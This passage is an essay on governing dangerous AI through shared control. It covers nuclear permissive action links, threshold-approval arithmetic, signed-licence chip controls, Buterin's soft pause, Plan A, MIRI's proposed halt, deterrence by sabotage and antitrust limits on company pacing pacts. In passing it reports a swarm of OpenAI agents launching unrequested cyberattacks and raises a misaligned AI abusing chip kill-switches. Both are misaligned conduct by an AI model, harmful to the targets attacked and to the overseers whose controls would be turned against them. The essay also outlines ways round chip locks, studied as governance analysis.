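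Permissive action links (PALs) solve a different problem. They are coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across bases in Europe, where allied forces could have seized or misused them. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those with American forces. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among the people a PAL keeps out, but identifies control over allies as the original motivation.

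PALs are a weaker precedent for shared power than they look, because they move control from the people near the weapon to whoever holds the code. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch. The two-person rule binds only the people who carry out the order. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering in 1975 after he asked what checks existed against an unauthorised launch order.

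Officials have also got round their own controls on nuclear weapons. From the 1950s, US presidents secretly authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, so that an attack on Washington could not prevent a response. The public learned of this only in 1998. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies it. A lock that prevents wrongful use might also prevent use in a real emergency, and people who worry about that will look for a way round it.

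### The arithmetic of several keys

A Minuteman crew needs two keys out of two. Threshold approval is the general form, in which an action needs the consent of at least k out of n keyholders. Suppose each keyholder has the same chance, p, of wrongly consenting to a harmful action, and that they err independently. The chance that enough of them consent is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

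Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i keyholders out of n. If each of three keyholders is 10 per cent likely to consent wrongly, the chance of a wrongful action is 27.1 per cent (1 − 0.9³) when one signature is enough, 2.8 per cent when two are needed, and 0.1 per cent when all three are needed.

Requiring more signatures makes it more likely that a justified action will be blocked. If each keyholder is also 10 per cent likely to refuse when the action is justified, a rule that needs all three signatures blocks 27.1 per cent of justified actions, while a rule that needs only one blocks 0.1 per cent.

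These figures hold only if the keyholders err independently. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that something captures all three at once, such as a government that can pressure them all or a flaw in software they share. The three-of-three figure then becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times the original.

| Signatures needed to act | Wrongful action | Wrongful blocking | Wrongful action, with a 5% chance of joint capture |
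|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 30.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% |

Adding keyholders hardly helps if the same pressure can capture them all, so their independence matters more than their number. With five such keyholders who must all sign, the chance that all are captured is still 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for two who are equally fallible but independent.

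The percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate them for a catastrophic technology. But the trade-off between the two errors is real, and the right threshold depends on which error does more harm. Launching a nuclear weapon by mistake is so bad that it makes sense to require every key. The choice is harder for AI because people disagree about whether it is worse to run a dangerous system or to let somebody switch off everyone's computers.

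### Vetoes inside organisations

An organisation can divide authority without cryptography by giving a committee the power to refuse. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research that could serve military or surveillance purposes. Researchers would stay free to investigate and publish. It argues that ethics statements record a risk without giving anyone the authority to act on it.

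Sahoo and colleagues' best precedent is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. The American system grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after penicillin became available. An institution that fails to maintain a working board can lose federal research money. But Sahoo and colleagues concede that boards vary in quality, that institutions can pressure them, and that they consider only risks to the people in the study. That last limit matters a great deal for a catastrophic technology, because nearly all the potential victims are outside the laboratory.

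They sketch a charter for a university committee with eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto needs five votes, and the committee has 30 days to decide. Researchers can appeal to a separate board that includes outside experts, and the committee reviews every veto once a year. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of voting for an unjustified veto, the committee would impose one about 0.04 per cent of the time. If each had a 10 per cent chance of missing a real danger, the committee would miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are surely too low, because eight people who read the same file, several of them employed by the same university, do not err independently.

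Critics of vetoes expect hostile officials to capture the committee that holds the veto and use it to suppress inconvenient research. They also object that the committee would be unelected and would slow research. Sahoo and colleagues answer with narrow triggers set in advance, published reasons, appeals and fixed terms, and they expect a review to take 30 to 60 days in projects that last years. On capture, they add that some risk of abuse is better than the certainty of continued militarisation. This persuades only readers who already accept that militarisation would otherwise be certain to continue. Their mathematical model can't settle the matter because it assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable. It puts enforceability in a chain of six actors at about 13 per cent without a veto and sets it at 100 per cent with one.

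Those who hold a veto can also find themselves unable to withstand the consequences of using it. OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sahoo and colleagues want laws against retaliation, which might have helped someone in Hering's position. Such laws would have done little for OpenAI's board, because the staff could take their skills elsewhere.

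### Signatures on chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing control over the computing power used to train and run AI models. An AI chip would start a large workload only after every required party had signed it with a secret key. The chip would check each signature against a matching public key, so nobody could forge approval without the secret key. The keyholders might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

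The proposal puts control in a physical object that is hard to copy or alter. A company can ignore a regulation and pay the fine later, but it could not run the workload without the signatures. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it. They cited PALs as a precedent, describing them as locks that need several authorised people. That description fits the two-person rule better than it fits PALs, which were designed to keep control in Washington.

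They also saw that the arrangement would make it harder for one reckless developer to act alone, but could put "enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They note that in ordinary politics, well-meant rules that give many stakeholders a veto have sometimes blocked the goals they were meant to serve. Keyholders also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the developer may regard those details as trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, might reduce this problem, but they need more research.

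Engineers have since worked out parts of the hardware. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls an essential circuit and has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Unless a newly signed licence renews the allowance, the block shuts off its circuit and the chip becomes useless. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about 0.5 per cent to the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

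Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, prefer a separate "guarantee processor", sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure together with the AI chip. The processor could check whether the chip is being used according to set rules, and it would erase its secrets or disable the chip if someone broke into the enclosure. They want the design to be open source so that governments that distrust one another can all inspect it. A licence might need approval from every government in a defined group, or from a majority of them.

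No one has built a prototype of the multi-signature version. For that reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, puts multiparty control in its lowest category, "speculative". Nobody has settled who would sign, how they would protect their keys, or what a chip should do when one signatory does not respond.

Some of the components are much further along. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into the H100 at manufacture. The chip can also count the operations it performs and check that its firmware, or built-in software, carries a valid signature. But Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into wide use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the same 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance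 against well-resourced states. If a serious programme began now, the controls would therefore reach wide use between 2032 and 2034.

*Resourced Authority* (August 2026) aims to keep the signatures from slowing down everyday computing by separating a slow decision from fast enforcement. The keyholders sign a licence with a compute budget and an expiry date, and the chip then enforces both without contacting anyone. A regulator could hold the signing key, or representatives could share it under a threshold rule. The hardware works the same way in either case, so a government could buy a system designed for shared control and keep the key for itself.

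### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an unusually specific scheme in January 2025. His first choice for regulating AI is legal liability, but the essay *d/acc* (2025) adds a "soft pause" in case something stronger proves necessary. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. It would work like this:

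1. Manufacturers fit a trusted chip to all new industrial-scale AI hardware. Consumer devices are exempt.
2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The trusted chip lets its machine keep running only if it receives all three.
4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies cannot authorise one without authorising all of them.
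5. If any body withholds its signature, all the machines stop when their current authorisation runs out.

Buterin expects that if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, a military will probably be responsible, and that governments will exempt their own armed forces from any safety law. The all-or-nothing rule would prevent such an exemption, because a signature that keeps the army's machines running also keeps everyone else's running. He prefers this to export controls, which rest on trusting one side and restraining the other. He also thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. The scheme would place little burden on developers until a crisis came.

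Buterin calls this a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. It would also take years to become effective. Cutting compute by 90 per cent requires at least 90 per cent of it to be in machines with the trusted chip. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new machine had the chip, older machines would still hold an eighth of the total after three years, and a pause would leave them running.

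Because the rule against special treatment applies to hospitals as well as armies, a pause would stop medical research and weather forecasting along with whatever had caused the alarm. An official with uncertain evidence might hesitate for a long time before ordering one.

The larger difficulty is that if AI hardware needs all three signatures to run, any one body can stop everything, even unintentionally. Suppose each body fails to sign one week in a thousand, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a budget dispute. The world's AI hardware would then halt at some point in about 14 per cent of years. Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce this to about one year in 6,400, if the failures are independent. But two complacent or captured bodies could then keep the machines running while the third tried to stop them.

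It is hard to see who would accept the three-of-three version of Buterin's scheme. It reverses the veto that Baruch fought in 1946, because one body can impose a halt and nobody can block it. A government would have to let officials at a foreign organisation switch off its companies' and its army's data centres. Countries with little AI hardware might agree readily, since they would gain a say and lose little. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, would lose the most. A visible disaster might change their minds, but the trusted chips would have to be in place before it happened.

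### Consent to run, or consent to stop

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments could use controls on chips to monitor legitimate research, hurt commercial rivals or deny computing to political opponents. He argues that no government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcement. Under his proposal, several parties would have to authorise slowing chips remotely, revoking their licences or disabling them outside an approved area. Tamper-evident logs would record each action for independent auditors, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body.

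If the keyholders cannot agree, Buterin's machines stop, while Gomes's chips mostly keep running. Buterin's rule protects better against a dangerous AI system, and the rule Gomes prefers protects better against the people who control the switch. Under either rule, whoever prefers the default outcome can get it by stalling.

Different thresholds for different actions might ease the conflict. For example, one body could have the power to impose a pause of a week or two, while a longer pause would need the agreement of two out of three bodies. A false alarm would then cause a pause of days instead of years. Nobody has worked this out in detail for chips, and Ansari says nobody has done so for schemes that would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip remotely.

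Three international bodies chosen as keyholders may look independent but rely on the same few governments for money and staff, which makes joint capture possible. Rivals are harder to capture together, so a scheme might give keys to states that distrust one another, or even let them halt each other's chips. But rivals also have more reasons to refuse a reasonable request. Measures that make joint capture less likely therefore tend to make deadlock more likely, and designers have to decide which risk is worse.

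Replacing a captured keyholder could also be difficult, because in Petrie's design the manufacturer builds the public keys permanently into the chip. Threshold cryptography partly solves this by letting several holders each have a share of one secret key and issue new shares without changing the public key. But the old holders must then destroy their shares, and nobody can be certain that they have.

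### Ways round the lock

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, says its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Sastry and colleagues raise a similar concern, and add that a misaligned AI system might use such a mechanism to disable computers. Requiring several keys guards well against theft, but a flaw in the chip's own checking circuit could let an attacker in without any keys. Intel's secure enclaves, which were supposed to protect data even from a computer's owner, have suffered repeated breaches of this kind.

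Ansari suggests a more modest standard, under which inspectors must be able to tell afterwards if someone has broken into a chip, but the chip need not be impossible to break into. The IAEA's seals on nuclear material work on this principle. The standard suits a treaty whose members have time to respond to a breach, but it would be much less reassuring if a single unauthorised training run could produce a catastrophic system.

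The easiest way around the lock is to use chips without it. Smugglers already evade American export controls, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A multi-signature chip would be less useful to smugglers because it would stop working without new signatures, but older chips would then become more valuable. Sastry and colleagues also expect restrictions to encourage excluded countries to build their own supply chains, and a country that makes its own chips decides what locks they have.

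Manufacturers could also bypass the lock less visibly, through a firmware update. A chip accepts new firmware that carries the right signature, which the vendor currently provides. If a scheme required three international bodies to approve each workload but left firmware updates to Nvidia, Nvidia could remove the requirement with an update, and the American government could order it to. Shared control would therefore have to cover updates as well as workloads. Publishing the design would help outsiders notice such a change, but they would still have to confirm that the factory built what the design shows.

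### Who has the power to bargain

The states that would negotiate over keys are very unequal. Gomes cites 2025 figures showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Chip design and manufacture are even more concentrated. Poorer countries could end up with hardware they can use but have no say in governing. Gomes proposes regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur to check compliance and settle disputes, and public money to help poorer countries adopt the new chips.

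These ideas would give weaker countries a formal role, but they don't explain why the United States would grant it. Gomes argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and that they could sell to more countries if buyers trusted the controls. This argument is somewhat persuasive for US allies. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch that somebody else controls. Sharing control of the switch could make them more willing to buy. But the argument gives Washington much less reason to give China a key, and gives China much less reason to rely on chips that American companies design.

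In practice, control has so far moved towards one company and one government. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced software that lets data-centre customers track where their chips are, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. A year later Nvidia made its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department.

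Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. It is one of three such bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

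These measures only locate chips, and no foreign government or international body shares control over them. If engineers later add an off-switch to the same system, it will be simplest to leave the switch with Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Other countries would have more influence if they asked for a key before buying the chips.

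## Can rival states and companies hold one another to limits?

Governments that refuse to share control of a dangerous technology can still agree on limits and monitor one another. No higher authority punishes violations, so such an agreement lasts only while each party expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles this way during the Cold War. Researchers have drafted similar agreements on AI for the United States and China, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began discussing one among themselves.

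### When cheating pays

Suppose a party gains g if it cheats undetected and loses L if the others catch it. If the chance of detection is q, its expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − q) × g − q × L

Cheating is worthwhile when this is positive, that is, when q is below g/(g + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent. This assumes that a cheat loses the gain if caught. If it keeps the gain, the threshold rises to g/L, or 25 per cent. Inspectors who catch one violation in three would deter cheating in either case, so a treaty can work with quite imperfect verification.

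Breaches are much harder to deter when a single success would be decisive, because the gain is then enormous. The last column of the table below assumes that the secret project takes a year and that inspectors have the same independent chance of finding it each month.

| Gain | Loss | Detection needed to deter | Detection needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% | 9.9% |
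| 1,000 | 40 | 96% | 24% |

Even the bottom row is optimistic, because a state that had finished a decisive weapon might be beyond punishment. L would then be close to zero and the threshold close to 100 per cent. The US Joint Chiefs had a similar worry in 1946, when they considered a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating too weak. On this formula, a 99 per cent chance of detection deters a rival only if the gain is less than 99 times the loss.

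Slowing a cheat down helps because it gives inspectors more chances to find the project. If the project in the bottom row took three years, inspectors would need only about a 9 per cent chance of finding it each month. Reducing what a cheat could gain also helps, and Grace argued that a cheat who expects the technology to ruin its maker has nothing to gain.

### How Plan A would work

The most detailed of these deals is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040.

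*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing. The deal would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain.

Most of the rules apply to chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need further permission to resell them. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which governments could declare to one another. Kokotajlo's team expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10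 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) puts the share of chips that governments would track at 98.5 per cent. Even if one side secretly held all the rest, the declared data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power. A secret project would therefore fall further behind as long as the declared ones kept advancing, which makes cheating less attractive.

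Plan A is also meant to make progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it, so that neither could collect the benefits and then leave. Each side would have a switch to halt the other's data centres. The United States might also build data centres in Mongolia, and China might build them in Canada, so that either power could destroy the other's machines without bloodshed and without attacking the other's territory.

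AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s. Most of the improvement would come from new data centres, because the plan holds back better algorithms, which are harder for rivals to measure. In the mid-2030s the parties would pause development once AI systems were as capable as a human genius. They would spend the pause on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and then deploy millions of the genius-level systems. Developers would also have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could judge the risks.

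### Would the deal hold?

Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two governments would still have to trust, among other things, the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and each other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the story goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

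The plan assumes that the verification technology will take one or two years to develop, which is at the fast end of the estimate Ansari cites for reliable on-chip controls. Those controls would then need several more years to come into wide use. Inspectors in data centres could cover part of the gap.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no decision procedures, a problem that better hardware would not solve. Somebody has to judge when a model has reached the agreed ceiling and when the ceiling can safely rise. If Washington thinks a new system is safe and Beijing does not, each can halt the other's data centres, so a disagreement about evidence could end the arrangement.

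The switches also deter cheating only if each side's switch still works after the other has used its own. A government that secretly disabled the foreign switch in its data centres could halt its rival's machines and keep its own running, a version of Bostrom's "safe first strike". Building the data centres in third countries reduces this danger, because missiles could still destroy them if the software failed. But both economies would presumably depend on these data centres by the 2030s, and a government might threaten to switch off its rival's in a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan.

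Even people who want a long delay disagree about whether to publish the algorithms. Some fear that researchers will discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that publication would give it to everyone. They would restrict such research as governments restrict nuclear weapon designs. The usual reply is that officials from both countries would still know the method, so each government could run it secretly, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe. This is a good reply, but it depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large data centres. If it no longer needs them, counting chips will not keep the deal working, whether the algorithms are published or kept secret.

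### Is Plan A a global regulator?

If the United States and China restrained each other as equals, much as Deudney's negarchy requires, the arrangement would not strictly be a global control regime, because no single authority would give orders to every state. Neither country would have to accept the kind of foreign agency Baruch wanted, which would have owned its facilities.

The claim is weaker for other countries. The chips in data centres would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them. If the rule covered a data centre in India or France, two foreign governments could each switch it off, and India and France could not do the same to them. They could refuse to join, but would then probably lose access to the most advanced chips. Such a country might reasonably feel that it had two global regulators instead of one.

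Two rival states would at least check each other's attempts to expand the rules. But they would not protect a third country from rules that suited them both, such as a ceiling that kept later developers permanently behind.

### A halt led by two powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the advance of AI altogether, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. People could keep using existing systems. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit new ones by the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

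- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model freely.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily evade the monitoring rule but would find it hard to break the ban.

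Better algorithms could make these limits obsolete, so the coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only listed methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

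MIRI's agreement would be governed by an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Each could verify compliance without relying on the other's inspectors. States outside the coalition would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and members could go further to disrupt a project that came close to superintelligence. MIRI's design is closer to global control than Plan A because the coalition claims a right to stop states that never consented.

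A halt also makes cheating more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips might lead the world if everyone else had stopped, whereas it would be unimportant beside the huge declared data centres of Plan A. Plan A also faces this problem once it pauses in the mid-2030s, although by then its members would have had years to improve their inspections.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also said that political will was lacking and that AI progress would make the agreement less effective, and both problems remain a year later.

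### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, and that fear of sabotage should deter both sides from seeking dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. To make an attack on a data centre less likely to start a general war, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear beforehand.

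This design needs no inspectors, because each state relies on its own spies. Critics doubt that spies can tell how close a rival is to a dangerous capability. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack, but a company approaches such a capability gradually, and often through changes in software that no satellite can photograph. A state might strike a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Developers can also copy a trained model to another site, so bombing a data centre may only delay them. American leaders would probably regard a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas as an act of war, whatever China intended.

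A threat need not be certain to deter a rival from pursuing a modest gain, as defenders of the theory can point out. That argument is much less convincing when the gain is a decisive lead in AI, the case the theory is meant to cover, because even a small chance of success could then be worth the risk.

Sabotaging or bombing a nuclear programme can delay it, but can also make later violations harder to detect. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded the secret programme that inspectors discovered ten years later. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did great damage, but they also led to inspectors losing access to the bombed sites.

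### Market access and overlapping rules

A gentler design would enforce standards through trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries instead of individual companies. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its own AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on uncertified AI, and could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries.

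Aviation works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023. Mexico had a strong reason to comply because its airlines need the American market.

AI is a harder case because companies now use it to make almost every kind of product, and a customs officer can't tell from a shipment of shirts which model planned the factory's work. The United States and China are also too important as markets for most countries to shut out. Trager and colleagues' scheme covers only civilian AI, so limits on military projects would need another arrangement.

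Governments may end up with many partial arrangements instead of one design. Political scientists call overlapping rules and bodies with no hierarchy among them a regime complex. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that a regime complex could suit climate policy better than a single treaty, because countries could move ahead on some issues while disagreeing about others. The nuclear order, with its separate inspectors, suppliers and alliances, developed in a similar piecemeal way.

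AI has the beginnings of a set of partial rules. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Export controls and national laws cover other parts of the problem. Partial rules are useful when harms add up, as with CFCs, because each country that complies reduces the damage. They give much less protection when a single breach is enough to cause a catastrophe, since a developer can move to whichever country has the weakest rules.

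### Can companies slow down together?

Companies have the same incentive to cheat as states. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

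Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

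Amodei's November essay rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. It also announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

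The delay looks much smaller when measured by the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two or three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. A company can therefore give up much of its lead over competitors and delay dangerous AI by less than a week, which is a good reason for companies to want an agreement before slowing down further. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security work Anthropic plans to do in that time.

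Amodei's proposed "waiting period" would do more. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

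Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also based their estimate on the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation. But both analyses put the benefit well below the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

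Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on capability. Such limits target the danger directly because they depend on a model's dangerous skills rather than its size. But a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, and tests can miss a skill. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Auditors can measure this in advance, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap.

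So far the companies have agreed to less. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord adds little to L, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise loses mainly its reputation.

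### Safety agreement or cartel?

An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly would normally be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote in September that some conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

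On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own words rather than leaked documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

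A sincere concern for safety may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings by encouraging low bids. The Court held that a group of competitors cannot justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A narrow agreement to share information about hazards would be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay better products, but the agreement to delay matters most for pacing.

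Senators had already tried to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Whether companies need one is still disputed. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

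Their suspicion has a sound economic basis. AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, so all of them could profit from a truce even if AI were perfectly safe. Amodei himself argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Protecting that advantage makes an agreement possible, but cartels offer their members the same protection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it now wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

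The design of the antitrust exemption could address part of this problem. The Defense Production Act allows American companies to cooperate in an emergency under a government-approved plan and use that approval as a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, the government used this power to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Under a similar arrangement for AI, officials could set the limit, attend the meetings and restrict the talks to dangerous research, excluding prices and customers. The companies would still have influence over officials who depend on them for technical knowledge.

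### When a third party stays out

A pact among American companies can last only about as long as their lead. Amodei puts that lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China for something like Plan A or MIRI's halt. An American company outside the pact could undermine it even sooner, unless the government made the limits compulsory.

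Certification can put heavy pressure on a small country that stays out, but if China or the United States refused to join, it would more likely divide the world into two trading blocs with different standards. Deterrence by sabotage applies to countries whether or not they sign an agreement. But a third state with a serious AI programme would complicate deterrence, because a government whose data centre failed might not know which rival to blame.

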